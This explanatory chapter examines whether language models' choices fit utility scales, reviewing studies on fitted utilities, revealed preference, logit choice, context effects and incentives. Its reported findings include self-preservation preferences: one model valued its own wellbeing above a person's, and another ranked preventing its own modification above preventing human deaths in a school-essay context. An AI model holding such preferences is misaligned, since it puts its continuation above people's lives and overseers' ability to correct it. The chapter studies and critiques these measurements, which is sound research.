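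## Do language models choose as if they had a utility scale?

Researchers can also apply these methods to a language model's own choices. They can ask it as many questions as they like, and it doesn't remember its earlier answers if each question starts a new conversation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to 23 language models this way and concluded that value systems emerge in them "in a meaningful sense".

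The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, they labelled two outcomes A and B, asked the language model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with a single letter. They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the language model chose each outcome.

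The researchers asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons and had similar estimated utilities. They then fitted Thurstone's model with a separate mean and spread for each outcome, 1,000 parameters in all, and tested how well the means predicted choices in other pairs selected at random.

GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted its usual choice in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random choices. Accuracy also rose with a language model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

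Accuracy depends only on the order of the utilities, so this is evidence for an order, which could be quite coarse. Suppose a chooser has a perfect ranking of 500 outcomes, but we know only which sixth of the ranking each outcome belongs to. If we guess whenever two outcomes fall in the same sixth, we will still predict about 92% of choices between random pairs correctly, because most pairs fall in different sixths.

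Since a fitted scale can hide cycles, Mazeika and colleagues looked for them separately by drawing sets of three outcomes. They report that the chance of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest language models. For GPT-4o, they give a higher value, a logarithm of −1.61, which is about 2.5% in the base-10 units of their plot, compared with 33% for the random chooser. Both rates are low enough to support an approximate order, at least among randomly chosen outcomes.

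Completeness is harder to test with forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy, and GPT-4o picked its favoured outcome in a pair 90.3% of the time on average. When language models are less decisive, they often choose the same letter whatever it stands for. GPT-4o answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, and still answered A after the two swapped places. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that answering A in both orders indicates indifference, and they found that counting such pairs as 50–50 made the utilities fit better.

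This example doesn't distinguish indifference from incomparability, because $7,000 is a large improvement. A small improvement would be more informative, as with the careers in law and music. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car, exact indifference would be an unlikely explanation.

### Lotteries, internal activity and open-ended questions

Mazeika and colleagues define utility as unique up to any change that preserves the order of outcomes, but several of their tests need more than an order. One test adds lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, to the list of outcomes. If the fitted utilities form an interval scale of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind, a lottery's utility should equal the average utility of its prizes. Suppose $100 has a utility of 0.6 and $0 has one of −1. The lottery's utility should then be −0.2, so a fitted utility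 of 0.1 would be an error of 0.3.

These errors shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −87%. The same trend appeared, less consistently, when the question left the language model to estimate the odds, as with an election. This is the most relevant evidence for an interval scale, because it compares distances inferred from noise with distances inferred from lotteries. But a small average error is weak evidence, because a chooser that merely ranked each lottery between its prizes could also produce one. If two prizes are only 0.6 apart, for example, any score between them is within 0.3 of the midpoint. Direct tests have been less favourable. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in language models, though fewer when the models reasoned more before answering.

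Another test measures whether language models value things as means to an end. In one of 20 scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't, and otherwise burns out and leaves. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. The fitted utilities of more capable language models came closer to this pattern. The match was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely. Like the lottery test, this one tests the distances between utilities as well as their order.

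To look for utilities inside the language models, the researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted each outcome's utility from the activity produced by that outcome alone. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did, while for one with 1 billion they did little better than chance. So the larger network's activity contains information about how it will rank an outcome. The probes don't show that the network uses this information to choose. Testing that would require changing the activity and seeing whether the choices changed too. Accurate predictions of choices are also evidence only for a ranking of the outcomes, not for how far apart their utilities are.

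In the test closest to ordinary use, researchers asked open-ended questions instead of offering two options. For example, they asked which painting from a particular museum the language model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the one with the highest utility. The largest language models chose the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This method checks only the top of the ranking, but it tests whether the ranking predicts behaviour in a different format. The answers might also agree because the language model names the most famous painting in both formats.

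### What an exchange rate between lives means

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They inferred these rates from its choices, and they note that it may deny such rankings when asked outright.

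To calculate a rate, they collected choices between different quantities of different goods, fitted utilities as before, and drew a curve through the utilities for each good X:

utility of N units of X = a × ln N + b

Here a measures how much the quantity matters, and b is the utility of one unit. The exchange rate between two goods comes from the quantities that give them equal utility. Suppose a is 0.5 for both American and Japanese lives, and b is 1.15 higher for Japanese lives. One Japanese life then has the same utility as N American lives when 0.5 × ln N = 1.15, so N is about 10.

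In principle, an exchange rate requires only an order. If one Japanese life and ten American lives have equal utilities, they will still be equal after any rescaling that preserves the order of the utilities. But the rate doesn't mean that GPT-4o values a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one, because on these curves ten lives are not worth ten times as much as one. Going from one life to ten adds 1.15 to the utility, and so does going from ten to a hundred.

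The rates are also very sensitive to a. If a were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same difference of 1.15 would make one Japanese life equal to about 100 American lives. A language model that slightly preferred Japan and ignored the number of lives would have an infinite exchange rate. An extreme rate can therefore result from insensitivity to quantity instead of a strong preference between groups. The researchers discarded goods whose utilities fitted the curve badly, but this wouldn't catch the problem, because a nearly flat line can fit well.

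Some exchange rates also extrapolate far beyond the quantities in the questions. For named individuals, the plotted amounts run from about 0.1 to 10 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), so the largest is about 100 times the smallest. The scale for the resulting exchange rates runs from 0.00001 to 1,000, but a choice between amounts that differ by at most a factor of about 100 can't directly confirm a rate of 1,000 to 1.

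### Choices from budgets

Economists have an older way to test for a utility function, which uses no model of noise. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy and what else they could have afforded. If someone buys one basket of goods when another costs no more, they reveal that the first is at least as good to them. If the other basket costs less, the first must be better to them, assuming they would always like more of something.

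Suppose a shopper spends $12 on fruit on each of two days.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What the shopper buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 5 pears | $9 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 5 apples and 2 pears | $9 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, the shopper could have had the other day's basket and kept $3, so each basket must be better than the other. No utility function can account for both choices.

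The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out this pattern and longer versions of it. If a chain of choices reveals that basket X is at least as good as basket Y, the chooser must never have bought Y when X cost strictly less than they were spending. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function accounts for all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that the chooser doesn't prefer extremes to mixtures.)

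Afriat's proof turns the question into a set of inequalities. We look for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each day, which represents the value of an extra dollar that day. On each day, the other basket's utility can exceed the chosen one's by at most λ times its extra cost. Here each basket costs $3 less than the one the shopper bought, so the inequalities are

u(Tuesday's basket) − u(Monday's basket) ≤ −3 × λ(Monday)

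u(Monday's basket) − u(Tuesday's basket) ≤ −3 × λ(Tuesday)

Adding them gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, so there is no solution. When the inequalities do have a solution, they have many. Andrews notes that many utility functions can fit the same finite set of budget choices. Passing the test therefore supports at most an ordering of the baskets, and usually an incomplete one, because the budget choices may not show how some baskets compare.

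Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly choices violate GARP. To compute it, we multiply every budget by the same fraction, count a basket as affordable only if it fits the smaller budget, and find the largest fraction that removes the violations. The shopper's index is 9/12, or 0.75, because each rejected basket cost 75% of the budget. A chooser who satisfies GARP scores 1. Andrews points out that the index can also be 1 when GARP fails, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one, but drawing prices at random makes this almost impossible.

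An index score is hard to interpret without knowing how someone choosing at random would score. With only one budget, every chooser scores 1. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 25,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from each budget averaged 0.60.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for someone else, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5's average index exceeded 0.997 for all four pairs of goods. The model also scored higher than people who did the same tasks. Its scores dropped when the researchers stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units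 per point, or had it pick from 11 options for each budget instead of dividing the points freely.

Very simple rules can produce high scores in a two-good test. Someone who always spends half the money on each good satisfies GARP at any prices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* proves more generally that a chooser of two goods can't violate GARP if the share it devotes to one never falls as that good becomes relatively cheaper. The worms behaved this way, so their feeding looked like utility maximisation. Andrews suggests testing language models on more goods and more budgets, where such rules are less likely to pass by accident. Rawat also objects that the theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets, while some tests of language models treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

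### Reading utilities from next-token scores

In some language models, researchers can observe the strength of a choice without repeating the question. For each token it produces, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. It then picks a token with probability proportional to exp(logit / temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls randomness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that this is exactly a logit choice model, the family that includes Luce's rule and Bradley–Terry. If the answer must be A or B, the log-odds of A equal the difference between the two logits divided by the temperature.

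We can read this gap directly from an openly released language model, whereas with a person we have to estimate it from win rates. Unusually, the user also controls the noise that sets the unit of the scale. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of every choice.

The formula alone is not evidence of a utility scale, since it would hold even if the logits were random numbers. The logits are also for the letters A and B in a particular prompt, so they can measure the utilities of the options only if the gap between two options' logits stays the same when the options swap letters or more options are added. Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve language models that answer without first reasoning in text. They asked the models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk.

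| What a language model had to do | Scores, where 1 is perfect |
|---|---|
| Answer with one of the letters offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Give two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
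| Keep the odds between two portfolios the same when a clearly worse third joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The first test, which Buchanan and Foster call "completeness", checks only whether the answer is valid, not whether it reflects a preference. The low scores for identical portfolios come from a bias towards one position on the menu. The researchers corrected for that bias in the other comparisons by averaging over both orders.

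The last row matters most for deciding the type of scale. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that adding an option nobody should want changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the language models' preferences are relatively stable in order but not in intensity. That supports an ordinal scale for these portfolios and counts against treating logit gaps as distances on an interval scale that holds for every menu.

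They also estimated each language model's attitude to risk by assuming that the value of a portfolio is

expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

All twelve had a positive β, meaning they were risk-averse, with estimates from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%. At a β of 0.003 their values are 7.5 and 8.9, so the riskier one is better. At 0.011 they are 6.2 and 0.5, so the safer one is better. The differences between the estimates are therefore large enough to change which portfolio is chosen, but the exact estimates depend on the assumed formula. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned one language model to have a chosen β, and report that its choices closely matched that target.

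### Inferring costs from medical decisions

Portfolio questions give the risks, but in most real decisions a language model has to judge the probabilities itself. Its choice then reflects both its beliefs and its preferences, as with the bets on rain discussed earlier. To separate the two, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four language models simplified medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, fever or a crying infant. They used one prompt to ask for the probability that the patient had the condition, and another to ask the language model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

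The researchers then used a logit choice model to estimate the disutility of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. If deferring is not an option and a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to diagnose illness whenever its probability is above 20%. A language model that starts diagnosing illness at a stated probability of 20% therefore appears to treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If its choices at that point reflected a belief of 40% instead, the ratio would be only 1.5. Yamin and colleagues found that adding moderate random noise to the stated probabilities barely changed their estimates, but this doesn't rule out a systematic bias in those probabilities.

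As with Bradley–Terry gaps, the assumed noise sets the unit of the costs, so the choices identify only the ratios between them. Each cost is the difference in utility between a correct decision and some other result, so these are ratios of differences, which are meaningful on an interval scale. The ratios depend on the researchers' assumptions that all correct decisions are equally good and that deferring has the same cost whether or not the patient is ill.

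To see how well the costs described behaviour, the researchers counted how often the language models' decisions were best given the stated probability and those costs. They did the same with the costs each model said it would use.

| Language model | Matches with the costs it stated | Matches with the costs fitted to its decisions | The same, after adding its own probability to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
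| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Fitted costs have an advantage over stated ones because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some of the decisions were also easy to match. In some settings the language models deferred almost every time, which a deferral cost near zero would explain whatever the costs of the two errors. Still, the stated costs clearly described the language models' decisions poorly.

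Interventions are a harder test. If beliefs and costs are separate parts of a decision, we should be able to predict the effect of changing one while the other stays fixed. When Yamin and colleagues told the language models which costs to use, the predicted improvements had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual ones. Most cost ratios moved in the right direction, though some overshot and others moved the wrong way. When the researchers supplied accurate probabilities instead, the correlation was −0.26. Seeing a probability also changed the fitted costs, so the language models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. The fitted costs therefore summarised decisions under one prompt fairly well, but they did not behave like fixed preferences that a language model could combine with new information.

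### From a good fit to having values

A good fit shows only that the chooser was consistent about the items on the list, because any complete, transitive ranking of a finite list has a utility function. For example, a chooser might always pick whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would say that it valued outcomes beginning with A, but fitted utilities would predict nearly all its choices on new pairs, and a probe could probably find its "utility" in a network's activity.

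Mazeika and colleagues compare language models with a random chooser, which rules out chance but not consistent rules of this kind. GPT-4o obviously isn't choosing alphabetically, but it could plausibly be ranking outcomes by how good people usually consider them. It could learn this ranking from text without caring about the outcomes itself. Such a ranking would be coherent, would become more accurate in more capable models, and would make those models' utilities resemble each other, as Mazeika and colleagues found. A model using it would also pass some of the lottery tests, because people usually rank a gamble between its prizes.

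In one of their experiments, they told a single language model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same model can therefore produce many different scales depending on the role in the prompt, so a fitted scale reveals little about whose preferences it represents. With no assigned role, the scale might represent the model's own values or those of the helpful assistant it was trained to play.

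Mazeika and colleagues could reply that they use "utility" in a technical sense, for a scale that represents whatever values an agent holds. In this sense, a language model has values if its preferences are coherent over a wide range of outcomes, wherever those preferences came from. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks language models' preferences are random. GPT-4o's choices on a few thousand pairs predicted its choices on others, which was not guaranteed, and the smaller language models were much less predictable.

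But having a utility scale in the technical sense doesn't support their stronger claim that utility maximisation shapes what language models produce. To support that claim, the scale has to predict behaviour outside the forced choices used to fit it, and the main evidence that it does comes from the open-ended questions. On those, even the largest language models gave the answer with the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time. A better test would compare the fitted scale with simpler predictors, such as an option's fame or its popularity with people, on questions where the scale and those predictors predict different answers.

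## Does a model's measured scale hold when the test changes?

If a fitted scale describes what a language model values, it should predict choices made under conditions different from those used to fit it. Mazeika and colleagues first tested this by rewording their questions. Three studies from June 2026 made larger changes. One put the questions inside writing tasks, another gradually improved one of the options, and the third offered models the outcomes they had ranked highly as a reward for good work.

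### Changing the wording

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rephrasing the question, and replacing the labels A and B with labels such as Red and Blue. The new utilities always correlated strongly with the old ones. The utilities also changed little when the questions came after long extracts from software repair work.

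These checks make it unlikely that the scale is an accident of wording. But none of the changes gave a language model a reason to answer differently, since a software bug has no bearing on whether saving a child is better than preserving an AI model. Ordinary tasks often do give a model such a reason. For example, a model writing a news article has to decide which claims to make to a particular audience.

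### Asking inside a writing task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five language models the same choices in five contexts. Four of the prompts said the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and the fifth gave only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering A or B.

In the first experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether each pair of contexts led to different choices. The difference was significant in 37% of 300 tests, when chance would produce about 5%. As a control, they varied only the wording or the temperature for one model. Rewording made a significant difference in 10% of tests and temperature in 5%, compared with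 37% for context on the same model. Relative to its own average, every model favoured the Global South in video scripts and the Global North when given only the bare question.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues, including averting a death in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing money, saving animals, nuclear war, and stopping an attempt to shut the model down. The researchers asked about each of the 1,225 pairs 20 times in each context and fitted a separate Thurstone scale to each context. The average correlation between the rankings from two contexts was 0.96. Yet on average across the five models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

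These two figures are compatible because small moves barely lower a correlation over a long list. If 48 of the 50 outcomes each moved four places, the correlation would still be 0.96, and the actual moves averaged 2.5 places. The 60.8% is also high partly because each outcome had ten chances to change, one for each pair of contexts. For a single pair, the average is 21.9%. So the broad order held while neighbouring outcomes often swapped places. Mazeika and colleagues also relied on correlations over a whole list, so their checks could have missed such swaps.

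A swap between neighbouring outcomes in the ranking can matter a great deal. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing modification of the AI above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only the bare question would have missed this. Outcomes involving animals moved most (3.1 places on average), followed by those involving human life (2.9), while world events such as nuclear war moved least (1.4).

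The models' values may not have changed. A person might defend one position in a school essay and another in a video without changing their mind, because they choose what suits each piece. The video script also requires a model to speak as the user, which comes close to assigning it a role. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what a model thinks the user expects. This distinction matters for learning what the model itself values, but not for predicting its choices, since the predictions from a scale fitted to the bare question will be wrong in the same way under either explanation.

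Trhlik and colleagues cite similar evidence from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They report that the model's pairwise preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, although the test covered only one model family and a narrow scenario about AI welfare.

A model's measured scale may also depend on the length of its answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied five small open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. For short answers, they had each model choose an action in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and scored values such as honesty and privacy by which actions it chose. For long answers, they asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important values first, and scored each value by how early it appeared. The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, though slightly more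 strongly after the assistant training.

Some of this weakness could come from measurement error. If one set of scores correlates at 0.8 with a repeat measurement and the other at 0.5, the expected correlation between the two sets is only √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, even if both measure the same values. Nair and Wang found that repeated long answers from one of the models agreed poorly with each other.

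### Exchange rates and the choice of zero

Trhlik and colleagues also report that "exchange rates" between outcomes vary with context. For each pair, they divided one utility by the other, ignored any minus sign, and compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest.

Dividing utilities requires a zero point, which pairwise comparisons don't supply, so the researchers gave the outcome "no change" a utility of 0 in every context. This is sensible because "no change" can be treated as neutral however the scale is numbered. The ratio then measures how many times larger one improvement on the present is than another. But every ratio also depends on where "no change" falls relative to the other outcomes.

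Suppose A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1 units above "no change" with the bare question. In a school essay, "no change" rises by half a unit and nothing else moves, so their utilities fall to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

| Ratio | Bare question | School essay |
|---|---|---|
| A divided by C, with "no change" as zero | 3 | 5 |
| A divided by B, with "no change" as zero | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| A divided by B, with C as zero | 2 | 2 |

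The utilities of A, B and C relative to each other are the same in both contexts. If C is set to zero, the values of A and B don't change. The model only appears to value A much more highly relative to C now when "no change" is set to zero.

The largest shifts are the least trustworthy, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small movements. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.10 to 0.02, every ratio with that utility in the denominator grows fivefold. This could explain why, for Mistral Small 4, one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of more than 155. Ignoring minus signs can instead hide a shift. If B's utility goes from 1 to −1, B has gone from better than "no change" to worse, but the size of its ratio with A stays the same. Sampling error also pushes the reported factor up, since the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect.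 Averaging over pairs of contexts instead of taking the extremes gave a typical shift of a factor of 1.55.

The choice of zero doesn't affect the results about rank, including the correlation of 0.96, the 60.8% and Claude's ranking of AI modification above human deaths, but it could change the factor of 2.47. A test could avoid this problem by comparing ratios of gaps, for example by checking whether the step from B up to A is always twice the step from C up to B.

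The exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues don't have this problem, because they match quantities with equal utility instead of dividing utilities. Trhlik and colleagues write that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between contexts, because the utility of a life divided by the utility of $1 million varies by a factor of almost two. But doubling the utility doubles the equivalent amount of money only if utility is proportional to money. Suppose utility is instead proportional to the logarithm of the number of dollars, the kind of curve Mazeika and colleagues fitted. If the ratio then rose from 1 to 2, the monetary equivalent of a life would rise from $1 million to $1 trillion.

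For the same reason, the factor of 2.47 neither supports nor contradicts the finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To test that finding, researchers would have to vary the number of lives in each context and see how many American lives the model values the same as a given number of Japanese lives.

### Making one option better

A scale should also predict what happens when an option improves. If a language model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer a better version of A to B as well. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with "ladders", each a series of seven versions of an outcome from the worst to the best. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write ladders from statements in Mazeika and colleagues' list, with the original statement as the middle step. Each ladder varied the quality of something rather than its quantity.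 People checked the ladders and flagged 35 for revision. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to confirm that the steps were in a clear order, and kept 100 of 146 ladders.

They compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per language model. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the models they tested both with and without reasoning, and also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant trend across the steps.

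| Language model | Passes, no reasoning | Passes, with reasoning | Significant trend, no reasoning | Significant trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
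| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered it for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Model size had no consistent effect, and the full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues had found that fitted utilities predict choices better in more capable models.

This criterion is arguably too strict, because one small dip makes a whole curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90%, which fail because of the two-percentage-point drop from 50% to 48%. They therefore report three less strict measures.

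The first is how closely the best curve that never changes direction fits the win rates. In the example, merging the 50% and 48% into 49% gives a curve that explains more than 99.9% of the variation. The average across all models was 93.2%, so most dips were small compared with the overall change in win rates. But the researchers fitted falling curves as well as rising ones, so a model that steadily preferred worse versions would also score well.

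The trend test checks whether win rates depend on the steps, and on average 77.2% of curves showed a significant trend. The test probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the 20 trials as independent when they were ten repeats of each of two prompts. The repeats were run at a temperature of 0, which makes a language model give nearly the same answer every time.

The third measure tests whether an option's step helps to predict choices left out of the fit. The predictions had an average AUC of 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the steps. So the language models responded to improvements, but less regularly than one fixed scale would imply.

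The strict test can also be too lenient. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% never falls, so it passes even though the improvements made no difference. Ajayi and colleagues note that the average curves for Claude Opus 4.6 were remarkably flat, and Opus also had the fewest significant trends. Its high pass rate may therefore partly reflect how seldom the improvements affected its choices. Reasoning reduced the share of significant trends in all six models, so some of the gains from reasoning may have the same explanation. A flat curve can be coherent, since someone may think that no generator, however good, is worth a human life, but it provides little evidence of coherence. It would help to know how many of the curves that passed also rose.

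How the researchers recorded choices also matters. A version of GLM-4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%. For this model, they used the probabilities of the two answers instead of counting choices. Probabilities very rarely tie exactly, and a drop from 50.1% to 50.0% is enough to fail. But the best-fitting curves explained 96.4% of the model's variation, one of the highest figures in the study.

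A temperature of 0 has the opposite effect, since the model always gives the answer with the higher probability. If the probability of choosing the ladder's option falls from 51% at one step to 49% at the next, the recorded win rate can drop from 100% to 0%. Ajayi and colleagues point to win rates near 0% or 100% as a sign that the models choose decisively, but at this temperature a nearly balanced choice would produce the same win rates.

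A better reason to take the failures seriously is that when the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, but only 41.3% of its curves passed. It would often choose step 5 over step 4, yet choose step 4 over a particular outside statement more often than it chose step 5 over that same statement.

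For a chooser with complete preferences, this is inconsistent. But a chooser who doesn't rank the ladder's statements against the outside statement could behave the same way. As with the careers in law and music, a small improvement would not decide the choice, so arbitrary influences could decide it. Pass rates were lowest for personal freedom and religion, and among the highest for the survival of humans and other species, which would fit this explanation. However, the comparison is weak because only three ladders were about personal freedom and one was about religion. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a language model to tell apart.

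### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

Both studies still asked language models to choose between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, instead tested whether a model does better work when success would lead to an outcome it prefers.

They first fitted Thurstone utilities for seven language models in four areas: saving followers of different religions, saving animals, saving people from different countries, and political policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. In the first three areas, they also rose almost perfectly with the number saved. These results are much more orderly than those from the ladders, for at least two reasons. Numbers are easier to compare than qualities, and a fitted utility combines comparisons between one option and many others, so a reversal in one comparison barely affects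 it.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which piece was better.

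| What the researchers compared | First version's share of wins, ignoring ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

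Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, even though the other changes showed that the judges could tell better work from worse. The judges declared a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons in the first row, so counting ties as half a win would bring the result even closer to 50%.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several explanations. Preferred outcomes did not reliably win more often when the utility gap was larger, as they should have if the outcomes had been too similar in utility. The models were not already doing their best, because an appeal for effort improved their work. Work for high-ranked outcomes was also no better than work in the version of the competition that was easily beaten by work done with the appeal. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

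### What can a null result on writing quality show?

The effect of a preferred outcome was probably at most about an eighth as large as that of the appeal for effort. In log-odds, the top of the confidence interval, 53.6%, is 0.14 above an even split, while the appeal for effort produced a shift of 1.20. Anyone who thinks fitted utilities work like strong desires, which make an agent try harder whenever it could get what it wants, has to explain why these models didn't try harder.

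A model could have a preference that doesn't change the quality of its essays. Similarly, a surgeon may care more about one patient than another and still operate equally well on both, because professional duty keeps those feelings from affecting the operation, though they could still affect other decisions. Developers train language models to do good work whatever the subject, which might have a similar effect.

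The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. The harmful outcomes are some evidence against this, because they led to worse work even though nobody would actually fund them. But Zhou and Ackerman picked outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse work could be a milder form of refusal. A model could refuse in this way without believing in the sponsor or weighing the consequences.

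The appeal for effort is also an imperfect comparison, because it is an instruction. It made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer pieces. The result shows that the models could produce work the judges liked better, but not that they normally hold back effort they would make for a good enough reward.

The design tests the effect of the number of lives more than the effect of bias between groups. Among outcomes about religion, the highest-ranked ones saved 1,000 people and the lowest-ranked saved one. The models often failed to write better in these comparisons even when far more lives were at stake, but this is little evidence about whether a preference for one religion over another would affect their work.

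Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". That is true when a preference acts through effort, which is the route they tested, but a preference can also affect a decision directly. They report that Slama and colleagues (2026), in *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?*, found that language models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, while the results for task performance were mixed or null. Donation advice closely resembles the forced choices used to fit the utilities, because in both the model's answer selects an outcome. In the writing tasks, the model's answer is an essay, and the outcome is only a side effect of that essay winning.

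An assistant that favoured some countries' charities could therefore give biased advice without working harder for them. To test for this, researchers could have a model run a small grants programme, randomly varying the applicants' countries and keeping everything else about the applications the same. If the fitted utilities predicted which applications the model funded, they would describe a bias with real consequences, even if they did not predict how well it wrote the award letters.
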